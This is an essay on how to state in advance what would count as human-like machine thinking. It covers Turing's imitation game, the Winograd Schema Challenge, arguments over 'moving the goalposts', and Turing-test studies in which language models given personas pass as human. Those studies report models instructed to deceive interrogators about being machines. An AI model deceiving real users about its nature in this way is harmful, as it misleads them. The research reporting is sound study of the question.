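# Moving goalposts in judging AI: how to say in advance what would count as human-like thinking

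## Why the question of machine thinking needs a criterion

People have argued about whether machines can think for as long as digital computers have existed, mostly by naming tasks a thinking machine should be able to do, such as playing good chess, holding a conversation, or passing a law exam. Machines have since done all three. Many onlookers then decided that the task had never required thought, and others accused them of moving the goalposts, which means changing the standard for success after seeing the result to avoid the conclusion the old standard supports. Judging that accusation requires a criterion, which is a stated condition for deciding, or helping to decide, whether a system has a given ability.

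In September 2026, two of the best-known people in the AI industry announced, without stating a criterion, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. AGI means roughly a system as able as people across most mental tasks, though definitions differ. On 3 September OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "I think we're there", according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). He left readers to decide whether the model qualified for them. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026) quotes the post in full. It gives the number of Nvidia chips used to train Astra but mentions no test. Eleven days before the post, Huang had told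 investors that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point".

Both men may be right, but neither people who doubt them nor people who agree with them have anything to check.

### Turing's substitute question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing opened with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to answer it by defining "machine" and "think". He reasoned that if the definitions had to follow ordinary usage, an opinion poll would have to settle the question, which he thought absurd. He replaced the original question with one about a game.

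A man, a woman and an interrogator play the imitation game. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to work out which is the woman. They communicate by teleprinter so that their voices don't reveal the answer. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, although the man can claim to be doing the same. Turing's new question was whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

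The machine therefore has to do as well as a man does at the same deception, but it need not deceive every interrogator. Later in the paper, Turing described a slightly different game, in which a man takes the woman's part. In the versions people run today, which mostly follow that one, a judge converses with a person and a machine and says which is which.

Turing's imitation game uses typed answers to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh to make it more human. The game also lets the interrogator ask about almost anything, and Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a sum and a move in a chess endgame. The imaginary respondent declines to write the sonnet, finds checkmate in fifteen seconds, and takes thirty seconds over the sum and gets it wrong by a hundred. The error fits the game because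 Turing assumed that a machine would do best by answering as a man naturally would, and one that added instantly and perfectly would be easy to identify.

He also disregarded how the machine works. He wanted to allow for a working machine whose own builders cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates, because they developed it largely by experiment. (He later restricted the game to digital computers, but argued that this excluded very little.) His description of such a machine fits a present-day language model reasonably well. The makers of this kind of AI system train it to predict text, and usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, but nobody writes out the steps by which it reaches an answer.

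Turing's imitation game gives the interrogator no view of how a machine produces its answers. If one machine reasons its way to a reply and another has the reply stored, the interrogator can tell them apart only if the difference shows in the typed text. The result also depends on the interrogator, so a careless judge makes the test easier. And the game tests for resemblance to people, which is narrower than thinking. Turing raised this last objection himself: a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but so differently from a person that it loses the game. He called the objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not worry us if a machine does play well. This leaves open whether a machine that fails can think, although a pass would count in its favour.

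Turing predicted that by around 2000, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. His standard was how well the computer did compared with the man, although people often quote the figures from his prediction as the pass mark of the "Turing test". A judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so a judge who is right 70 per cent of the time can still tell the players apart to some extent.

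Turing also predicted that by the end of the twentieth century, educated usage would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He expected the meaning of "thinking" to widen to include machines. He added that the original question could not be dropped entirely, because people would disagree about whether his imitation game was a proper substitute for it. They did disagree, and as machines improved, people often narrowed the meaning of "thinking" instead.

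### Tasks that lost their standing

The usual examples all appear in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, an essay from late 2025:

- **Chess, 1997.** IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion. Chess had long served as a stand-in for thinking. Critics replied that the machine had won by brute force, and chess lost much of its place in discussions of intelligence.
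- **Go, 2015 to 2017.** The program AlphaGo beat the world's best players at a game more complex than chess. By then the standard under discussion was breadth, which no program for a single board game could meet.
- **Professional exams, 2023.** OpenAI's GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers take to qualify. Few people concluded that it had a lawyer's mind.
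- **Conversation, 2025.** GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, passed a version of Turing's own game, and the news hardly covered it.

The victories on this list are much better documented than the demotions. The Scientific American essay supports its claim that standards have moved mainly with a thought experiment, in which people in 1995 see the AI of 2025 and call it humanlike. This is plausible but untested. Thin news coverage could mean that people had changed their standard, but it could just as easily mean that they were bored or had expected the result. The people who said before 1997 that chess needed thought also may not be the people who talked about brute force afterwards, so general opinion could have shifted without any one person changing their standard.

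Still, people who worked in AI or wrote about it noticed the pattern long before language models. It is called the AI effect, the tendency to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Three remarks about it circulate widely, and people often treat them as the same remark.

The best-known saying about moving goalposts in AI is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", or Tesler's theorem, after the computer scientist Larry Tesler. That wording comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who credited it to Tesler in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Tesler later said that his actual words were that *intelligence* is whatever machines haven't done yet. Hofstadter's version could be a harmless observation about the name of a research field, which people stop applying to a technique once it becomes ordinary software, whereas Tesler's is about what people will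 admit to be intelligence.

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote in *Machines Who Think* that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said that this was not thinking. She also described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb the successes of AI and leave its researchers with only the unsolved problems.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in a 2002 article in *Wired* that once people understand how a piece of intelligence works, it loses its magic and they call it mere computation. If he is right, people should credit a system with intelligence for longer when nobody understands how it works. Language models seem to be a counterexample, because many people dismiss them as mere statistics even though the people who build them cannot explain in any detail how they arrive at a particular answer. Perhaps a rough idea of the mechanism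 is enough to make people stop seeing a system as intelligent. Or perhaps the motive is the one that Scientific American attributes to Hofstadter, a wish to reserve something for human beings.

Such a motive would not make the demotion wrong. Someone can have a self-serving reason to say that chess does not require general intelligence and still be right.

### The opposite error

People also make the reverse mistake of crediting a program with understanding it doesn't have. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a program called ELIZA. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist, mainly by turning the user's statements into questions. If a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, ELIZA would ask whether he had. The program had no information about boyfriends or anything else. Some users still responded to it emotionally and began to speak of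 it as though it understood them. Weizenbaum wrote a decade later that brief contact with so simple a program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because of its output, when the program is far too simple to understand anything. In Hofstadter's example, a cash machine displays "THANK YOU" and a naive customer might suppose that the machine is grateful.

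ELIZA's users may have been less deluded than Weizenbaum's phrase suggests. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularized the term "ELIZA effect", found that some users tried to expose the program, while many more avoided questions that would have made it talk nonsense. It is hard to help keep up an illusion in this way without suspecting that it is one. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, who studies digital media, has argued that longer sessions usually turn into a kind of play. Weizenbaum presented his secretary as having been taken in by the program, but his daughter Miriam objected that the woman might simply have needed a place to express her feelings. Some of what passes for the ELIZA effect may therefore be people using a program for comfort or amusement without being fooled by it.

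Turkle's observation also bears on the imitation game. ELIZA does not refute Turing, even though this trivial program got credit for understanding through typed text alone. Its users had come to talk, and many of them protected the program by avoiding questions that would expose it. Turing's interrogator is trying to identify the machine, has a person to compare it with, and will ask exactly those questions. ELIZA does show that an impression formed in friendly conversation is very weak evidence of understanding.

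The two effects can shape how people judge the same system at the same time. One person confides in a chatbot and feels understood, while another watches it solve a hard problem and calls it autocomplete. Neither has said what would change their mind. Guarding against only one of the errors doesn't help much. Someone who worries only about being fooled can keep raising the standard forever, while someone who worries only about being unfair to machines will end up setting it so low that even a cash machine meets it.

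### Abilities and markers

Both errors are easier to make when people confuse an ability with a marker of it. A marker is a task or achievement that people take as evidence of an ability but that is not the ability itself. In a driving test, for example, an examiner watches a learner for well under an hour on local roads and infers how that person will drive for decades, including at night, in snow and with distractions in the car. The inference is mostly good enough, but a learner who has memorised the examiner's usual route can pass with much less ability than the licence implies.

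A *sufficient marker* is a task where success shows that the ability is present. A woman who swims across a lake can swim. If she turns back halfway, that is only weak evidence that she can't swim across, because the water may have been cold.

A *necessary marker* of an ability is a task that a person who has the ability would not fail. For example, a man with good eyesight who cannot recognize the word "exit" above a door cannot read English. If he does recognize it, he may still be unable to read a newspaper, since people can memorize how that one sign looks.

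Turing offered his game as a sufficient marker of thinking and said fairly plainly that it was not a necessary one. Most people who name a task for machines are less careful about this distinction, which causes much of the quarrel over goalposts. Suppose a critic in 1990 says, "Computers can't even beat the world champion at chess." If the critic means that winning would prove thought, then after Deep Blue's victory the critic cannot consistently hold that beating the champion takes thought, that Deep Blue beat the champion, and that Deep Blue did not think. If the critic means only that a thinking machine would be able to win, then Deep Blue's victory removes one objection, and the critic can consistently raise another.

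The sentence about chess fits both readings. Before the match, it sounds as if a machine that wins will be credited with thinking. Afterwards, the critic can say that winning was only ever a minimum requirement, and nobody can refute this because the critic never said which was meant. Enthusiasts can use the same ambiguity to treat a task that was only ever a minimum requirement as proof that the machine thinks.

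Giving up a marker can also be right. Before strong chess programs existed, the evidence that champion chess required general intelligence was that every champion had been human, and humans have general intelligence whether or not they play chess. Deep Blue was new evidence on that point. When is a change of standard fair, given that some old standards were bad? How can someone word a standard in advance so that they can be held to it when the result comes in? Which proposed standards, from definitions of AGI to hard tests to original research, have held up against the machines of late 2026?

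## What moving the goalposts is, and when revising a test is justified

A person moves the goalposts when they change a standard they themselves stated, after a result has met it, because they do not want to accept the verdict. If any of these conditions is missing, the accusation fails, though the person may still be wrong about the machine.

A group can also be guilty of moving the goalposts, but only if its members shared a standard, as a prize committee with published rules does. "The sceptics" have no shared standard, just as "the voters" have none when one election goes left and the next goes right.

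The motive is the hardest thing to establish, since nobody announces it. It helps to imagine the opposite result. Suppose a critic said in 1996 that beating the world chess champion takes thought, then said in 1998, after Deep Blue had won, that chess is only a matter of searching through moves. If the critic would have cited a loss in 1997 as evidence that machines can't think, instead of saying it meant little because chess is only search, the point about search was an excuse.

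### Four things that look like it

An honest change of mind can look like moving the goalposts, because in both cases an AI passes a test and someone then proposes a new one. The person may have learned that the old test was a poor marker of human-like thinking, made a vague claim precise, or moved on to a different question. The new test may also come from someone else, who never accepted the old one.

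An accusation of moving the goalposts can easily treat many critics as if they were one person. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk from early 2024, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that chess was seen as the pinnacle of human strategic insight until Deep Blue won, and then everyone claimed they had always known it would. He said the same happened with Go, after which the doubters wanted a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and a long-standing critic of AI hype, replied under the published text, "You're rewriting history." He remembered chess programs improving so gradually that Deep Blue's win was no huge surprise, though nobody was unimpressed, and he said AlphaGo's win surprised everyone. Aaronson answered that he vividly remembered doctrinaire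 sceptics who trivialized each milestone right after a machine reached it, but conceded that this did not describe everyone. Neither of them named a person who had said one thing before a match and something different afterwards, which is the evidence needed to settle the matter.

The two also had a bet, which recorded their positions more reliably than memory would: Aaronson had put $100 on an AI winning IMO gold by 2026, and Davis had bet against it. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems. In a statement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the IMO's president confirmed that Google's model had earned 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal score. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) still discounted the result, because the five problems happened to be no harder than ones AI systems could already solve,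 and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. Its author had written down before the contest what it might reveal. Discounting the result on those grounds doesn't deny the systems' ability, because the argument is that they already had it.

Making a vague claim precise can be hard to distinguish from moving the goalposts. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in an early version of GPT-4. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that the two sides in the dispute that followed largely agreed about what the model did, but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. They had no shared standard that either side could have moved. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a vague concept with an exact one "explication", and he wanted the new concept to be exact, fruitful, simple and close to the old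 use. A critic may be tempted to choose among the possible exact versions after seeing which of them the machine satisfies. This breaks no earlier promise, but excluding the system doesn't count in the new definition's favor if the critic chose the definition to exclude it.

Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had been collecting silly mistakes by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an exchange that Aaronson published, the psychologist Steven Pinker considered whether critics would be moving the goalposts if later models stopped making those mistakes and the critics found others. Pinker thought it depended on the question. If the question is whether human language works the way GPT-3 does, the mistakes are only one kind of evidence among many. Another is the amount of training. GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, which Pinker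 put at about 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children get pretty good at language after three years. He argued that science should not permanently fix a single benchmark (a set of tasks with a scoring rule) for such a question, because researchers need better instruments as they learn more.

That seems right for the question about human language. But someone who used the same mistakes to predict that bigger models would keep making them can't use this defense. If the mistakes stop, that person has to accept that the prediction was wrong.

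Standards also change without anyone deciding to revise them. People became much less inclined to see fast, accurate arithmetic as a sign of intelligence once calculators were common, and *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) suggests that spellcheckers and search engines may be having the same effect on how people see spelling and encyclopedic knowledge. Someone who no longer admires mental arithmetic isn't trying to avoid the conclusion that calculators think. But what people admire in each other isn't evidence for or against that conclusion.

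People can also lower a standard to declare success. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 30 per cent of its judges into thinking it was human, according to the website Commonsense Reasoning, and its promoters announced that it had passed the Turing test. Turing had given the 30 per cent figure as a forecast for 2000, not as a pass mark. The chatbot also posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for poor English and gaps in its knowledge. A company that chooses its own definition of AGI could likewise lower the standard to announce that it has achieved AGI.

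### What an honest revision costs

The remaining case is the person who has learned that the marker was poor. According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025), such a revision can mean either that people are redefining intelligence to exclude the latest system or that they now understand better what intelligence is. Some arithmetic helps to tell these readings apart.

Let T be the claim that a system thinks, and suppose that before the test someone gives T a probability of 0.2. They believe that a thinking system would pass nine times in ten and an unthinking one only one time in ten. In symbols, P(pass | T) = 0.9 and P(pass | not T) = 0.1, where the upright bar means "given". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

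P(T | pass) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

Now somebody discovers a shortcut that would let an unthinking system pass eight times in ten. With 0.8 in place of 0.1, the calculation becomes 0.18 / 0.82, or about 0.22. The pass now provides almost no evidence of thinking, so a person who learns of the shortcut is justified in lowering their estimate from 0.69 to 0.22.

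The discovery changes the value of a failure too.

| Probability that the system thinks | If unthinking systems pass 10% of the time | If unthinking systems pass 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After a pass | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| After a failure | 0.03 | 0.11 |

If most unthinking systems can pass the test, failing it is weaker evidence that a system doesn't think. A sceptic who put the probability that earlier systems were thinking at 0.03 because they failed must now raise it to 0.11, about four times as high. An honest revision therefore weakens the earlier case for doubt. Someone who keeps the 0.03 for the old failures but uses 0.22 for the new pass is relying on two incompatible estimates of how hard the test is.

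If the only reason for the 0.8 is that a machine passed and machines don't think, the argument is circular. But a pass can be a reason to suspect the test even before anyone finds a shortcut. Suppose the person had been unsure from the start, and thought it equally likely that unthinking systems would pass 10 per cent of the time or 80 per cent of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the test is the easy kind from 50 to 76 per cent. It also raises T from 0.2 to 0.33. Someone who was unsure about the test should therefore trust it less after a pass, but also think the machine more likely to be thinking. A critic whose estimate of T never rises, however many tests the machine passes, must have been certain beforehand that the tests were worthless, and so should not have cited failures on them.

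This is an instance of a general rule that failing a test can't support your view if passing it wouldn't have changed your view. The probability you hold before a test must equal the average of the two probabilities you would hold after it, weighted by how likely each result is. In the original example, a pass has a probability of 0.26 and a failure 0.74, so the average is 0.26 × 0.69 + 0.74 × 0.03, or about 0.2, which matches the probability before the test. If a pass would leave you at 0.2, a failure must also leave you at 0.2 for the average to stay the same.

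A pass and a failure can change our confidence by different amounts. Once the shortcut is known, a pass adds 0.02 and a failure takes away 0.09. It is therefore consistent to hold that a failure would show a good deal and a pass very little, which is roughly how a necessary marker works, but not that a failure would show something and a pass nothing at all. The same rule applies to enthusiasts, who cannot count a pass as evidence if they would have blamed a failure on a badly worded question.

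### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a good case to apply these ideas to because its creators wrote down what they thought a pass would mean, and two of them later explained why they had been wrong.

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge around 2010 as a replacement for Turing's game. Its questions test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. In one, a trophy won't go into a suitcase because "it's too big", and the program has to say what "it" is. Any English speaker knows that it is the trophy, and that if "big" is changed to "small", it is the suitcase. Every question belongs to a pair like this, and the examiner picks one of the two at random. A mechanical rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right for one question and wrong for the other, so it scores 50 per cent, the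 same as guessing, while people score around 95 per cent.

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), which set out the full proposal, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern argued that a program would need common sense to answer their questions. Their hardest example, adapted from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, concerns town councillors who refuse angry demonstrators a permit because "they" feared or advocated violence. "They" means the councillors if the verb is "feared" and the demonstrators if it is "advocated". Levesque and his colleagues found it "wildly implausible" that any statistical property of the two verbs could account for this switch. A reader has to know something about councils and demonstrations that the sentence doesn't mention, and using such knowledge is what people informally call thinking. The researchers wanted questions that were "Google-proof", meaning that a large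 collection of English text would not be much help.

They also considered claiming that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is very probably thinking in the full human sense, but settled for the weaker claim that it is very probably behaving in a way that we would say shows thinking in people. They added that a program that got the answers wrong obviously had serious gaps in its understanding. So they offered the challenge as close to both a sufficient and a necessary marker of thinking. If statistical approaches turned out to work better than explicit knowledge, they wrote, "so be it". Yet a page later they wrote that a system using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything resembling reasoning, would not conform to the spirit of the test. They could therefore have either accepted or rejected a statistical system that passed.

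Programs improved fairly quickly on the Winograd Schema Challenge. The only contest, in 2016, had six programs and 60 pronoun problems, and the best program scored 58 per cent. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that on the standard set of 273 sentences, one language model reached 72.5 per cent in May 2019 and another, RoBERTa, reached 90.1 per cent that November. RoBERTa had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary text, and a different group of researchers then trained it further on problems of this kind. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) describes the resulting model's accuracy as human-like.

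Two of the three people who wrote the 2012 paper, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, also co-wrote *The Defeat*. *The Defeat* concludes that AI systems beat the challenge without anyone solving the problem of common sense, and that it "was a mistake to assume" that working out pronouns requires common sense.

Part of their evidence is that some sentences were never Google-proof. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house in a storm, and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and rarely about repairing trees, so word counts alone are enough to pick the roof. Other researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273, or 13.6 per cent. This is a flaw in the test, but it doesn't explain the score. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would average about 57 per cent, far below 90.

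For the rest of the explanation, Kocijan and colleagues rely on work by Yanai Elazar and others, who blamed lenient scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and knowledge that had leaked in from the models' huge training data. When Elazar's group corrected for these, the models' scores dropped significantly. The complaint about leakage is open to argument, since people also get their common sense from what they have heard and read. As Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge, though, that work covered models trained specifically for the task, not the later systems that succeeded without such training, which limits how widely the revision applies. The 0.8 in the arithmetic above is an estimate about a particular kind of unthinking system with a particular shortcut, and we need a new estimate when a different kind of system passes.

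Davis and Morgenstern had stated a standard, and they granted that the machines had met it. They could have objected that RoBERTa's 90 per cent is still a little below the human score, or that the 273 sentences were public, whereas the 2012 paper called for hidden ones. The charge that they moved the goalposts fails because they did not change their view of the test to explain away the result. Their new view matches objections that other people had raised long before there was a result. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would only lead clever engineers to brute-force tricks, "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". A year later another researcher, Craig Boutilier, asked the challenge's designers whether they would be convinced of a system's intelligence if it passed this test and nothing else. Anyone can also check the flawed sentences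 without knowing which machine has taken the test. And Davis and Morgenstern wrote that they had been wrong, rather than claiming that they had always meant something else.

However, if a system can pass without common sense, as the revision holds, then the failures up to 2016 were weaker evidence of missing common sense than they had seemed. Their proposals for new tests are also less satisfactory than their explanation of the earlier results. They wrote that the abilities of systems such as ChatGPT, "even if consistent", do not prove that intelligent agents exist, but this leaves open what abilities would. Instead of short questions, they suggested free-form answers about long documents, new tasks that a system carries out from spoken or written instructions, or an interactive interrogation. They had a good reason, since tests with clear-cut marking are easier to game. But an interrogation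 without a pass mark lets the interrogator decide afterwards what counted, which is the problem with Turing's game that Levesque had set out to fix.

### Dismissals without a standard

Aaronson's sharpest complaint is about critics who never state a standard and so cannot be caught changing one. He uses "Justaism" for the habit of saying that a language model is "justa" next-token predictor (a program that guesses the next word or piece of a word), or "justa" gigantic autocomplete, and treating the matter as closed. When one commenter told him that GPT only seems to interpret sentences, he replied that it would then only seem to change civilization. Calling a model a next-token predictor may be accurate, but nothing follows from that description without a further premise about what such a program cannot do.

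He asks such people to say what kind of conversation with a stranger would convince them that there is a mind at the other end, whether it takes humour, poetry or scientific brilliance, and then to imagine having the same conversation with a machine. He thinks Turing wanted the same. In *I Had A Dream*, a blog post from January 2026, he asks people who regard language models as dressed-up lookup tables to say what real intelligence is, what a brain does at its most basic level, and how they can tell that a language model is doing something different in kind.

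Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that if a simple training goal implied a simple system, people would be "just next-child producers", because evolution selected their ancestors for leaving descendants. They also ask for consistent goalposts. If an elementary blunder counts as evidence that a model has no cognition, similar human blunders should count as evidence that people have none. They don't make this complaint about everyone who doubts that language models think. Philosophers and linguists who argue that a system can master the form of language without its meaning have at least said what they believe is missing.

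The best reply to Aaronson came from Seth Finkelstein, a commenter on his talk, who thought Aaronson was picking off the weakest arguments. A stronger version of "it only seems to interpret sentences" is that GPT has no internal worldview. Aaronson answered that the weak arguments dominate large parts of linguistics, cognitive science and AI ethics, and that he couldn't cover everything in an hour-long talk. Even if he is right about those fields, he hasn't answered the stronger argument. Researchers can also test that argument, because a system without any picture of the world ought to fail in situations that its training text doesn't cover. Similarly, "it's just word association" was a good objection to 37 of the Winograd sentences because people could show which sentences it applied to and why.

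Aaronson's demand for a standard applies to him too. In his exchange with Pinker, he admitted that he has no principled definition of general intelligence. He instead offered a clear case, an AI that says whatever Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster, so that given the physics of 1904 it would discover special relativity in a few hours. Pinker objected that this only postpones the definition. He is right, but the case is still useful because anyone who accepts it has agreed that at least one thing would be enough to count. It doesn't help judge systems that fall short of Einstein, which are the ones people argue about.

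### Whether GPT-4 was already AGI

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued in an online discussion that GPT-4 is AGI and that he would be moving the goalposts if he said otherwise. He said the meaning of "AGI" should be up to the researchers who use the term to set their work apart from narrow AI (programs built for one job), and that GPT-4 is certainly not narrow. He also said that GPT-4 does at least as well as a randomly chosen human on most tasks that people can describe and complete entirely in text. Critics object that GPT-4 can't write a coherent series of novels or run a big engineering project, which most people can't do either.

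Demski says that denying GPT-4 the title would be moving the goalposts for him, and he expects for many others, because it fits a definition that the Demski of 2014 "might have been perfectly happy with". The "might" is important because he is reconstructing his earlier opinion, not quoting a record of it. He also gives no measurement to support "most such tasks", and the result depends heavily on which tasks are included. GPT-4 would probably do better on tasks that take ten minutes than on tasks that take a month.

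In the strongest reply Demski received, the respondent granted that GPT-4 fits the words "artificial general intelligence" but argued that this meaning leaves out what makes humans important, which is their capacity for unbounded technological progress, including building machines cleverer than themselves. The respondent thought that this capacity needs a name and that "AGI" was a reasonable choice. Demski agreed that the distinction is important but preferred a name like "transformative AI".

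This disagreement about labels matters because the choice affects what gets recorded. With a new term, people can write down that GPT-4 met one standard and has not met another. If they keep the old term and change its meaning, the first result is lost, along with the evidence that everyone who predicted no machine would get that far was wrong.

### False summits

*Summits and Goalposts*, a blog post by gus1365199, defends changing one's mind about tests by comparing the experience to reaching a false summit, a ridge that looks like the top of a mountain until walkers reach it and see higher ground behind. Getting close to a human ability can similarly reveal a requirement that nobody had noticed. The blogger's example comes from a class on friendship with chatbots. A student who had close online friends, known only through text, realized that those friendships had always carried an assumption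 that they would meet if one of them happened to travel near the other. The student would have been hurt if a friend had come to town without getting in touch, but had never had to put this into words until chatbots came along.

The blogger uses an idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos to separate false summits from excuses. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers who trusted Newton's laws proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it had to be. Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the Earth at the centre, had explained awkward observations by adding small extra circles to the planets' orbits, which fitted the old data but predicted nothing new. A good revision in the AI debate should resemble the search for Neptune. The critic says what intelligence is, builds a test for it, and risks being wrong, as the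 makers of the ARC-AGI puzzles do when they publish a harder set that current systems fail.

A critic can go on indefinitely deciding that each test machines pass was the wrong test. Someone who has been wrong about five tests in a row should doubt their ability to choose a good one, and that doubt should extend to the sixth. The maker of a new test that machines fail has predicted that current systems will score badly, which is easy to check on the day of publication, but may not have committed to what a high score would show. Without that commitment, each new test can be progressive in Lakatos's sense while the conclusion "not yet intelligent" never changes.

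A revision also doesn't have to be right to be fair. Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculations had led Galle to Neptune, later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. He reasoned much as he had about Neptune, and he told other people where to look, so they could find out that he was wrong. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades and never confirmed it, and in 1915 Einstein's new theory of gravity accounted for the orbit without it.

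## Four things "human-like thinking" can mean

A pocket calculator gets the same sums as an accountant. It doesn't work them out as an accountant would, it never had to learn arithmetic, and nobody supposes that it finds the job boring. With a calculator it is easy to keep these facts apart. With a language model people often run them together, because "it thinks like a human" can mean any of four things:

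- **Same results:** the system does as well as people, or answers as they would.
- **Same method:** it reaches those results by the same kind of process.
- **Same learning:** it picks up unfamiliar things as people do, from about as little practice.
- **Same experience:** it feels like something to be the system, as it does to be a person.

A system could meet any one of these without meeting the others, and evidence that is excellent for one can be worthless for another.

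### Same results

Behavioural tests give direct evidence of whether a machine gets the same results as people. The best-known recent test of conversation is a version of Turing's game. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had interrogators chat by text with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then say which was the human. The interrogators, 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online, played 1,023 games. All the language models received short instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human. Some also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a fifteen-minute game with newly recruited players.

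The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human.

| System | Students, 5 min | Online, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Online, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
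| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

If interrogators can't tell a machine from a person, they should pick the machine as the human about half the time. Jones and Bergen therefore counted a system as passing if interrogators picked it as the human at a rate not significantly below 50 per cent. Interrogators who guessed at random would also produce a rate of about 50 per cent, so the researchers included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Interrogators identified ELIZA as the machine in more than three games out of four, so they weren't just guessing.

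Interrogators who couldn't tell the difference would have picked GPT-4.5 as the human half the time, but they picked it over real people 73 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen explain this by saying that interrogators compare each partner with their own ideas of how people and AI talk, and GPT-4.5 fitted their idea of a person better than many people did. Some interrogators chose ELIZA because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude.

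The interrogators also asked few questions of the kind Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so a machine that showed all its knowledge would have revealed that it was a machine. Bergen told UC San Diego's news service, in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". The result establishes that these models, with suitable instructions, can pass for a stranger in a short text chat. It provides little evidence about their ability to do things that the interrogators didn't ask for.

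An obvious worry is that the persona did the work, and that the researchers who wrote it deserve the credit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, got around this by asking ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own instructions. They ran the test in Finnish, a language with far less training text than English, and predicted in a public document beforehand that people would catch the model. They were wrong. In 36 games the final verdict was right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with three people undecided. (The software did tell the model how long the human's answer was, which may have helped it.)

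But 36 games is not many. The 95 per cent margin of error on Segersven and Henttonen's figures is wide enough that Finnish judges in general might be right about two times in three. A result that is not significantly better than chance doesn't show that judges are only guessing, and if it counts as a pass, almost any machine can pass a small enough study. For *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one of themselves from ten years of messages and tested it on that author's friends and colleagues, who picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. This doesn't differ significantly from chance either, but the researchers decline to call it a pass.

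Success in typed chat also doesn't carry over to every other setting. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogues, human judges correctly told humans from machines 73 per cent of the time.

When judges can't tell a machine's output from people's, either the two really match or the judges are missing something. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities and found differences in the text that most people missed. The study collected written answers to questions about short stories involving irony, deception and misunderstanding, and showed judges one human answer and one AI answer at a time. People were worse at telling GPT-5's answers from human ones than they had been with GPT-4's, though still better than chance. Yet a simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors distinguished GPT-5's answers from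 human ones with about 92 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 itself was also a much better judge than the people were.

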